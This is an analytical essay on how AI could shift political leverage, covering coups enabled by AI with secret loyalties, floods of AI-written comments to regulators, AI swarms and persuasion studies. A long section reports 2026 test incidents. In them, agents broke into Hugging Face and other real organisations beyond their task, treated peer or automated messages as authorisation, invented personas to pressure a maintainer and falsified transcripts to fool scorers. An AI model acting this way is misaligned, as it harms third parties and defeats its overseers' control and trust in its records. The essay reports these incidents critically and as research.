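Workers today can oppose AI without damaging anything, through strikes, lawsuits, planning objections and boycotts. These are lawful in most democracies, even when they cost a company a lot of money. They are part of the influence that people stand to lose, so counting them as sabotage would mistake a defence against that loss for a cause of it.

Some of the most quoted figures do not separate withholding effort from doing damage. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, reported in 2025 that 31% of the employees it surveyed admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Its examples included refusing to use AI tools. This fits Veblen's idea of a withdrawal of efficiency, but writing a memo without a chatbot does not damage the employer's ability to function. Writer also benefits if executives think they need help with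 adoption, so the survey is poor evidence of a revolt.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly used petitions, public hearings and lawsuits, and they objected to noise and to water and electricity use as well as to AI. Some of the delayed projects may also have had other problems. The residents still had leverage that does not depend on their jobs, because developers need land and permits.

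Violence has been more scattered. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo driverless taxis in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. In April 2026, police arrested a man suspected of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He was reportedly worried about human extinction rather than employment. Neither case much resembles the attacks of 1830, when people destroyed the machines that had taken their work.

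Employers and governments have meanwhile gained better ways to watch people. In an OECD survey published in 2025, about 90% of American firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across the four European countries surveyed and was 40% in Japan. Many of these tools are simple and do not need advanced AI. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. A student who expects this may stay away from a lawful protest, even if the software makes many mistakes.

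### Seizing a state with few helpers

A small group can also take over a government more easily when it needs fewer people to run it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that coups have usually required cooperation from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems could do that work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might be able to seize power with almost no human help.

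Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 95% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number needed to ten, the chance rises to about 60%. Real conspirators watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and a plot can survive some refusals. But the example shows how replacing soldiers and clerks with AI could make a plot more likely to succeed even if nobody's opinion of the government changed.

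Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could deploy AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, which would remain when the army or civil service adopted those systems. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. Sabotage fits the third case best, since the plotters could disable the communications of officials who would otherwise resist.

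These routes to rule by a few people depend on AI that can do far more than write reports. Armies still consist mostly of people, so a plotter who controls the ministries' software may not control the soldiers. Secret loyalties would also have to go undetected in tests by buyers, who have good reason to look for them. Davidson and colleagues propose such tests, along with rules that AI systems must refuse to help with a coup. They also propose wider access to powerful systems, so that no one official or company has a large advantage.

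AI companies might also put pressure on a government without replacing it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines a few firms becoming so important that they could "launch the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by withdrawing their services. If a country's hospitals and tax offices ran on one company's AI, this could do as much damage as a cyberattack. Carvalho considers his scenario an unlikely extreme, and the threat of such a strike depends on competitors being unable to catch up. AISI's finding that open-weight models are only months behind in hacking suggests that competitors could catch up, though a government that had built its systems around one supplier would still need time to switch.

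### Keeping leverage

Redistribution could remove some of the reasons for conflict. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more societies need welfare systems that prevent some people from losing too much. The Swing riots partly support this, since labourers with other ways to earn a living rioted less. But England already had poor relief when the riots began in 1830, and it was under strain. Relief that depends on the goodwill of those who pay for it can also be withdrawn, like the temporary transfers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

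Drago and Laine also argue that a country that taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that do not. This objection seems strongest when states believe they are in a race for dominance, and weaker in ordinary economic competition, where rich countries have long combined high taxes with successful industries.

Ownership would last longer than relief because people would not have to win the same payment every year. In the ten-year example, workers who received a secure 30% stake in the country's output this year would have no reason to revolt, since they would get the same 300 without the risk. South Korea and Taiwan similarly redistributed farmland when they feared communist uprisings. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the South Korean reform of 1949 covered half of the farmland and the Taiwanese reforms about a quarter. Both countries stayed relatively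 equal, but neither became a democracy until much later.

A stake in an AI company would be safe only while courts enforced it, so ownership cannot replace political rights. Carvalho thinks elites would have a motive to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms once they no longer needed the population. He puts much of his hope in competition policy, which would keep any one group of owners from becoming too powerful. Voters also have some leverage over how governments use AI, if they use that leverage while officials, judges and soldiers still have reason to respect an election.

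Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and answers to individual users, so that workers keep some bargaining power. They also want better protection against AI catastrophes, partly because security threats encourage people to call for centralised control. Repeated sabotage could have the same effect. A government facing attacks on its water and power systems may demand emergency powers, and frightened citizens may grant them without a clear end date.

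## Overloading and discrediting institutions

Courts and elections can restrain a government that claims emergency powers, but only while they keep up with their work and people accept the results. Someone can therefore disable an institution without breaking any equipment, by sending it more work than it can handle or by destroying people's trust in it.

Overload is a growing danger because many institutions have relied on the effort that writing takes to limit their workload. A legal complaint used to take days to write and a letter to a regulator took an evening, so people who cared only slightly rarely sent one. Because each letter took effort, a hundred different letters also suggested to officials that a hundred people cared. AI can write such documents in about a minute, which removes the limit and makes the number of letters a less reliable sign of how many people care.

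### How a queue fails

In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and an office deals with them one at a time. The average time a case spends in the system, including the wait, is

1/(capacity − arrivals).

If the office can handle 100 cases a day on average, the results are as follows.

| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days |
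| 99 | 1 day |
| Over 100 | Grows without limit |

With 110 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about 10 cases a day and reaches 2,500 after 250 working days. Delays become long even before arrivals reach capacity, because the office cannot use idle hours on a quiet day to process cases that arrive later. The closer arrivals get to capacity, the fewer quiet days the office has to catch up.

If an office can handle 100 cases a day and already receives 95, an attacker who sends four more a day makes the average wait five times as long. The same four cases would lengthen the average wait by only a quarter if the office received 80. A saboteur would therefore look for an institution that is already short of staff, as many courts and agencies are.

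Harder cases have a similar effect. If every case takes 10% more work, an office that could handle 100 cases a day can handle only about 91. If 90 cases arrive each day, each then takes 1.1 days instead of 0.1.

Real offices can deal with urgent cases first, and some applicants give up when the wait gets long. Staff may also spend less time on each case, so an overloaded institution may make worse decisions without a visible backlog.

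### Letters to an air-quality board

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

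The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reported that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said AI had not written the emails, although customers were using the AI tool for other campaigns. He would not explain how the company had produced them. It is therefore uncertain whether AI wrote any of the comments in this best-known case of AI-assisted commenting.

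It is also unclear how many of the emails were genuine. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on them. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of emails sent without the person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Clevinger suggested that people had forgotten, which is possible after so many months. He also said that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, only about one in 25 needed to respond to account for the emails. But Takemura also reports that several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, and that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

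Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink said the platform had made the difference. But Klink has a reason to advertise his success, and the board had other reasons to vote no. An earlier version of the story, GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reports that a US attorney had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. About 250 people also joined the meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have decided it, but nobody has shown that they did.

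The board voted as planned, so the emails did not create a backlog. But if many were fake, they may have given board members a false idea of what the public wanted. Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that regulators had received under their names through another platform. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group accused in a Bay Area dispute over heat pumps claimed victory in October, after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes.

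### Lawsuits, papers and insurance claims

Better data are available for American courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases brought by people who were not prisoners. The share in which someone acted without a lawyer rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, across about 2.8 million filings, and the rise persisted after adjustment for earlier trends.

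The increase coincided with the spread of chatbots, though other things also changed in those years. The kinds of case involved are stronger evidence that AI was helping people draft their complaints. The increase was concentrated in cases that need formulaic documents, such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, and did not appear in more complex ones.

If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed the same, a rise from 11% to 16.8% in the share without lawyers would mean about 7% more cases overall. In the queue model, when an office goes from 80 arrivals to about 86, the average time barely changes. When it goes from 93 to about 99.5, the average time rises from a seventh of a day to two days. The new cases may also need more work. According to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Shah and Levy found that they involve more motions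 (formal requests that a judge has to decide). They warn that a surge in filings could overwhelm courts that need human judgment at every stage.

But many of these people could not have afforded a lawyer, and some may have had good cases that they would otherwise have dropped. Getting more people into court increases their influence if the court listens to them. So far the benefit is doubtful. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says that people without lawyers still very rarely win. Some research finds that AI has little effect on outcomes, and other data suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often. People can also benefit without winning in court, since a debt collector may settle or drop a claim once the debtor files a competent reply.

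Scientific journals have a different weakness, because the people who submit papers also review them. Suppose every paper needs three reviews and each researcher writes two papers a year. Each researcher then has to review six. If AI lets everyone write four papers, each has to review twelve, and those who are busy writing may refuse. A journal that runs short of reviewers may accept careless reviews, or ones written by AI. The researchers are not attacking the journal, and most would probably prefer fewer papers and better reviews. But a researcher who writes less while competitors write more risks losing a job or grant to them.

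In healthcare, insurers and hospitals can both automate their side of a dispute. US insurers often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment, and in 2025 the American Medical Association reported that physicians were concerned that AI was increasing denials. This concern doesn't show that denials increased, and doctors have an interest in fewer denials. In a hypothetical case, an insurer refuses 1,000 requests a month, and hospitals appeal only 100 of the refusals because each appeal takes an hour to write. With AI, they appeal all 1,000. The insurer's staff can review only 200, so the insurer buys software to answer the rest. Patients who appeal by themselves now compete with hundreds of automated appeals for the attention of the remaining staff. If the software also makes it easier to refuse requests, the number of disputes can keep rising even though neither side wants to damage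 the other.

### Sabotage or self-interest

One way to tell sabotage from self-interested use is to ask whether the sender would still benefit if the institution handled every case promptly and well. A tenant who uses AI to fight an eviction would still benefit, but a company that files hundreds of objections to delay a competitor's permit by two years would not. By this test, nobody has shown that any of the cases above is sabotage. Even the air-quality campaign apparently aimed to win a vote rather than to disable the agency, although using people's names without permission would be a deception whatever its purpose.

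The penalties in the contest model deter a saboteur by making an attack more expensive. If they applied to everyone who sends too much, they would also deter honest users such as the tenant. The two are hard to tell apart because a saboteur's filings can be lawful and look like everyone else's. Honest use also helps the saboteur, since each increase in ordinary filings brings the institution closer to its limit. An office already receiving 95 cases a day takes far fewer extra filings to overload than one receiving 80.

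### AI swarms and false majorities

An institution with plenty of capacity can still fail if people stop trusting it. A losing candidate's supporters accept an election result only if they think officials counted the votes honestly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how AI could undermine such trust. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

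Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text at the same time, which made them fairly easy to detect. The accounts in an AI swarm could each have their own slang, interests and posting habits. They could join separate online communities and gradually express the same doubts in each, leading people to believe that others had reached the same view independently.

False independence is harmful because groups often judge well only when their members' errors differ. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the vote will be unanimous but right only 60% of the time. A swarm would make copied votes like these look independent.

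Schroeder and colleagues also describe swarms that harass journalists until they withdraw from public life, or that spread doubts about courts, election commissions and statistics offices. In their most extreme scenario, people lose so much trust in elections that they accept a postponement as an emergency measure. A swarm can do some of this damage even after people discover it, because once they know that many accounts are fake, they may dismiss real ones. Politicians can also call their genuine critics bots.

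Schroeder and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and call the harms conditional. The best-known earlier operation gives reason for doubt. When Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that such operations were limited by the cost and slow pace of human work, and that AI could remove those limits. But the operation may also have failed because most people never saw the posts or did not care, and using AI to write more posts would not give people more time to read them.

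It is also unclear how much swarms would gain from tailoring messages to each reader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive and another that found only small effects.

### Persuasion experiments

There is better evidence on how well AI persuades people who do pay attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Most groups of human persuaders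 had a strong incentive to try hard, because the best in each could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They became slightly more persuasive, though the improvement could have been due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

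The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart, so better arguments may not be enough to defeat a dishonest campaign.

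In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control chat, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

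A real campaign would also struggle to get voters into these conversations. The policy discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. If 2% of voters had one such conversation, the average attitude among all voters would move on a 100-point scale by about 0.26 points immediately and by 0.04 points some months later. A campaign could do better by talking to people repeatedly or just before a close vote, but the experiments did not test either. They also compared the AI with strangers, and a friend, a union representative or a family doctor might be more persuasive.

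The experiments are therefore evidence that AI can change minds in a conversation, but only weak evidence that it can decide an election. They are even weaker evidence that it can reduce trust in institutions, because changing someone's view of a policy is different from convincing them that the courts are corrupt. Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuasive AI could favour rich campaigns, or the companies that decide what their models will argue for. It could also help a small charity that cannot afford canvassers, and leave voters better informed if its claims are true.

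### Damage from ordinary use

Law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) that AI damages civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press even when nobody attacks them. They call AI a "death sentence" for these institutions and give three reasons. People who hand their thinking to AI lose skills and fail to pass them on. Automated decisions remove the points at which somebody would have stopped to reflect or object. People who deal with machines instead of each other lose the relationships that give an institution a shared purpose.

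In one hypothetical case, a citizen receives a bill for $100,000 in unpaid taxes. The tax office cannot explain how its AI reached the figure but assures her that the system makes no calculation errors. Even if the bill is correct, she has been given no reasoning that she could challenge, and she cannot know whether her neighbour would get the same treatment. This is a real problem with AI decisions that accuracy alone would not solve. The office could reduce it by making an official responsible for giving reasons, although the official would need enough time and skill to check the AI's work.

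Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never make clear what they are comparing AI with. In a summary reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he complains that they seem to have ideal institutions in mind rather than existing ones. A chatbot that gives mediocre legal advice is worse than a competent lawyer but may be better than no help at all. Gary Marcus praises Hartzog and Silbey's essay but thinks its argument applies to current generative AI and not to every possible kind (*How Generative AI is destroying society*).

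Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the essay for the online law journal Jotwell, thinks Perlman's question somewhat misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about how institutions keep people committed to shared rules, not only about what services they deliver. But he sees AI as speeding up a decline that had already begun. He notes that trust had been falling for years before chatbots, and that leaders of newspapers and universities had already stopped defending their own rules.

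Perlman's objection to the "death sentence" claim seems right. Hartzog and Silbey offer a theory and examples but don't compare institutions with and without AI, and the technology can help people write to a court as well as let them avoid learning to write. Their argument is more convincing about institutions that rush to adopt AI because they can't keep up with their work, since those institutions have the least time to check what the AI does.

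### How institutions respond

An overloaded institution can charge for entry, check identities, close the channel or let AI sort the cases. Each measure would reduce the load but also take influence away from somebody.

Fees deter people with little money before they deter sponsored campaigns. If regulators charged $5 per comment, sending 20,000 would cost $100,000, which is less than the $150,000 that Chevron gave the Bay Area group. A retired tenant might stay silent to save the $5. Fees also do not always work. American federal courts charge $405 to file a civil case, yet people without lawyers filed 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. A court could raise the fee until filings fell, but the people it deterred first would not necessarily be those with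 the weakest cases. A deposit that the court returned unless it found the case abusive would be fairer, though litigants would still need the money upfront.

Identity checks would directly address letters submitted in the names of people who never sent them. The Southern California air district is considering a secure portal for comments. Such checks would not stop real people from sending AI-written letters, and they would not help courts much, since litigants already give their names. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that attackers can hijack verified accounts, and that whistleblowers and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. They suggest systems that confirm a person is real without publishing their identity. An undocumented immigrant may still not trust a government portal to keep their identity secret.

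Closing a channel for public comment is the most reliable way to stop a flood of fake letters, but it is also the worst for ordinary people. If a regulator accepted comments only from recognised organisations, or only from people who attend a hearing, lobbyists and large firms would still reach officials by other routes, but a nurse on the night shift would not. Officials can also close a channel unannounced, by ignoring everything sent through it. A saboteur who wants the public to have no say has then succeeded, even if the fake letters persuaded no one. Something similar could happen online if readers protect themselves from AI swarms by trusting only famous accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect this to strengthen celebrities and political elites, although it could also help newspapers that check their facts.

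AI sorting keeps the channel open and could greatly raise capacity. If it lets an office that receives 99 cases a day handle 120 instead of 100, the average time a case takes falls from a day to about an hour and a quarter. It could group 20,000 near-identical letters so that an official reads the argument once, and translate letters from people who do not write English well. People with unusual cases are the most likely to lose, since the software may file their problem under the wrong heading and nobody may look again. Senders will also learn how to get favorable treatment from the software, and those with lawyers and consultants will probably learn first. Whoever sets the sorting rules will influence which complaints officials see, and the office may later find it hard to work without the software.

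Hiring people is an older way to raise capacity. Even a small increase in staff is useful, by the same formula that makes small attacks so harmful. At 99 arrivals a day, enough extra staff to handle five more cases daily would cut the average time from a day to about a sixth of a day. Taxpayers would have to pay for those staff every year, even when there are few cases, and a legislature that wants a weaker court or regulator can create the same overload by refusing to fund them.

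## Agents that exceed their orders

A government that sends AI agents to sabotage a rival may cause damage it did not order. Suppose a ministry tells its agents to delay a rival's chip factory by a month. The factory is well protected, but the company that supplies its electricity is not, so the agents disable the power company, which also supplies two hospitals. The order did not mention hospitals because nobody at the ministry had thought of them. Human saboteurs might do the same, but most would understand that the ministry would not want to cut power to hospitals, and some would ask before acting.

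Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such unsanctioned actions "genie behavior". Like a genie in a folk tale, an agent may follow its orders too literally. It may also ignore limits that its orders state. Either problem becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. If each agent has an independent 0.5% chance of attacking something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such attack is about 5% with ten agents and more than 99% with 1,000. Real agents are not independent, because they can share information and give each other instructions.

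The best evidence comes from AI developers and a British government institute, whose agents attacked outsiders in 2026. Most of these incidents were tests, and none was a campaign by one rival against another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some agents that were stuck found ways to contact each other and reach the internet. About 93% of the tasks they discussed during the incident were among those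 198.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained the flags, and they hoped to learn more about the scoring from data on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

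The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A state that releases similar agents against a rival could therefore find them inside its own systems.

The agents' influence on one another seems to have mattered a great deal. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board during its active periods, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but they expected the group's research to be useful and tended to help their "peers".

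In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but they did not stop the attack. In a sabotage campaign, an order to attack could similarly come from an agent with no authority to give it.

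Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. During earlier training, the company had unintentionally rewarded some of the cheating.

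Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI for their investigation and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for its explanation of that.

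### Other attacks by agents under test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment.

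The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in every run that the company's systems were real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it obtained to get further into a security company it had not set out to attack. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that the internet it was using was fake. An experimental model broke into the third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

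Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This is a convincing account of how the attacks began, since Anthropic had given the models false information and no limits on where to search, but a less convincing account of why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had better information. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion, and the earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

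AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test in July. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a human attacker could use. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, mostly in one long sequence, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

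AISI's instructions were partly to blame, because in some runs they gave agents the false impression that the task could be solved only by going beyond its intended limits. OpenAI adds that AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but had not told the agents how they could use the internet. Yet agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task within those limits.

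Clearer limits did not fully prevent unauthorised attacks in a later AISI test, which was run entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. Such attacks reach victims through software they trust. GPT-5.6 Sol carried one out in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

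Astra often asked for permission before acting. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Agents may also treat a commander's similarly vague instructions as approval.

AISI acknowledges that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI says Astra keeps to its authorised limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, because an agent writing software for a colleague has fewer reasons to attack anything. AISI's test is closer to sabotage because its agents had an offensive task.

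In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security counts this among the attacks that AI systems carried out during testing. If the agent had come from a hostile country, Australia might have suspected espionage.

### What this implies for sabotage

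The developers and AISI had removed some of the safeguards that normally block attacks. When OpenAI later restored ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software in a similar test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about sabotage, because a saboteur would also have to remove the safeguards that block attacks. The saboteur could set its own limits instead, but AISI's experience with Astra suggests that written limits are not always enough.

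The tests may also show that good defences shift some of the danger to less protected organisations. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were stuck on tasks they could not solve, and a saboteur's agents could get stuck in the same way on a well-protected target. They might then turn to a poorly protected hospital or supplier that seemed to offer a way in. Better protection would still be worthwhile for the target.

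A state might supervise its agents more closely than a laboratory supervises a test. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that used Claude, had people approve the most important steps. But closely supervising a large campaign takes many people. Spending ten minutes a day on each of 700 agents would take about 117 hours of work a day, or 15 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking every agent once an hour would require about 117 reviewers on duty at all times. A large intelligence service could staff that, but every wait for approval would slow the attack, and agents can still do a lot of damage between hourly checks.

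Damage that no one ordered may deter some careful governments, as poor control does in the contest model, but it also makes truces harder to keep. Two governments may sincerely agree to leave each other's hospitals alone, but the agreement will not last long if both sides' agents occasionally attack one.

The developers have changed how they test. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or in most of their training. After the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI is also training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day its review found signs of internet access. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions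 a temporary halt in training. AISI is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

These measures should reduce accidents at the organisations that adopt them. But a government running its own copy of a model does not have to adopt them, and it may dislike any control that could interrupt an attack.

### When a victim blames a government

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. For several days, then, OpenAI could not have admitted responsibility, because it did not know that its agents had carried out the attack.

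A company can usually wait a few days for an explanation, but a government in a crisis may feel it can't. It would see hundreds of coordinated intruders working day and night from computers in a rival country. Some might be hiding where they came from or using false identities, as an agent in AISI's live test did without orders. The government could reasonably take this for the work of an intelligence service.

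To tell an unordered attack from an ordered one, the victim would need to know who operated the agents, what instructions they had received, when the operator learned what they were doing, and whether the operator then tried to stop them. The victim's own records may show where the attack came from, but the operator holds most of the other evidence. The Decoder reports that METR, the organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. That estimate assumes the operator would cooperate, and a government would be reluctant to show a rival the records of its cyber operations.

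The records may also be unreliable. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained entries the agents had falsified. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scoring software rather than people. But a government trying to prove its innocence with such records would have to show that neither its agents nor its officials had altered them.

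A victim could also look for clues in the attack itself. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems that no person controls. Two of the signs they recommend looking for are an agent doing far more than its task requires and a mismatch between great skill and a trivial aim. The attack on Hugging Face would have shown both, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to pass a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

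Such clues become much less useful if governments learn to fake them. Suppose that, before looking at the details, a victim thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival government ordered the attack. It expects the aim to look pointless in 60% of unordered attacks and 10% of ordered ones. If the aim does look pointless, the chance that the attack was ordered falls to 40%. But if governments disguise their attacks so that half of the ordered ones look pointless, the chance falls only to about 77%. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public information cannot identify such systems quickly or with high confidence, and that nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case.

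This uncertainty already arises in real attacks. In late 2026, an AI-powered attack shut down many online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that some were still unavailable on the fifth day, and that the government had not said who was responsible. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says people might wonder whether "rogue AI" was behind this and other outages, but offers no evidence that it was. A person using AI seems more likely.

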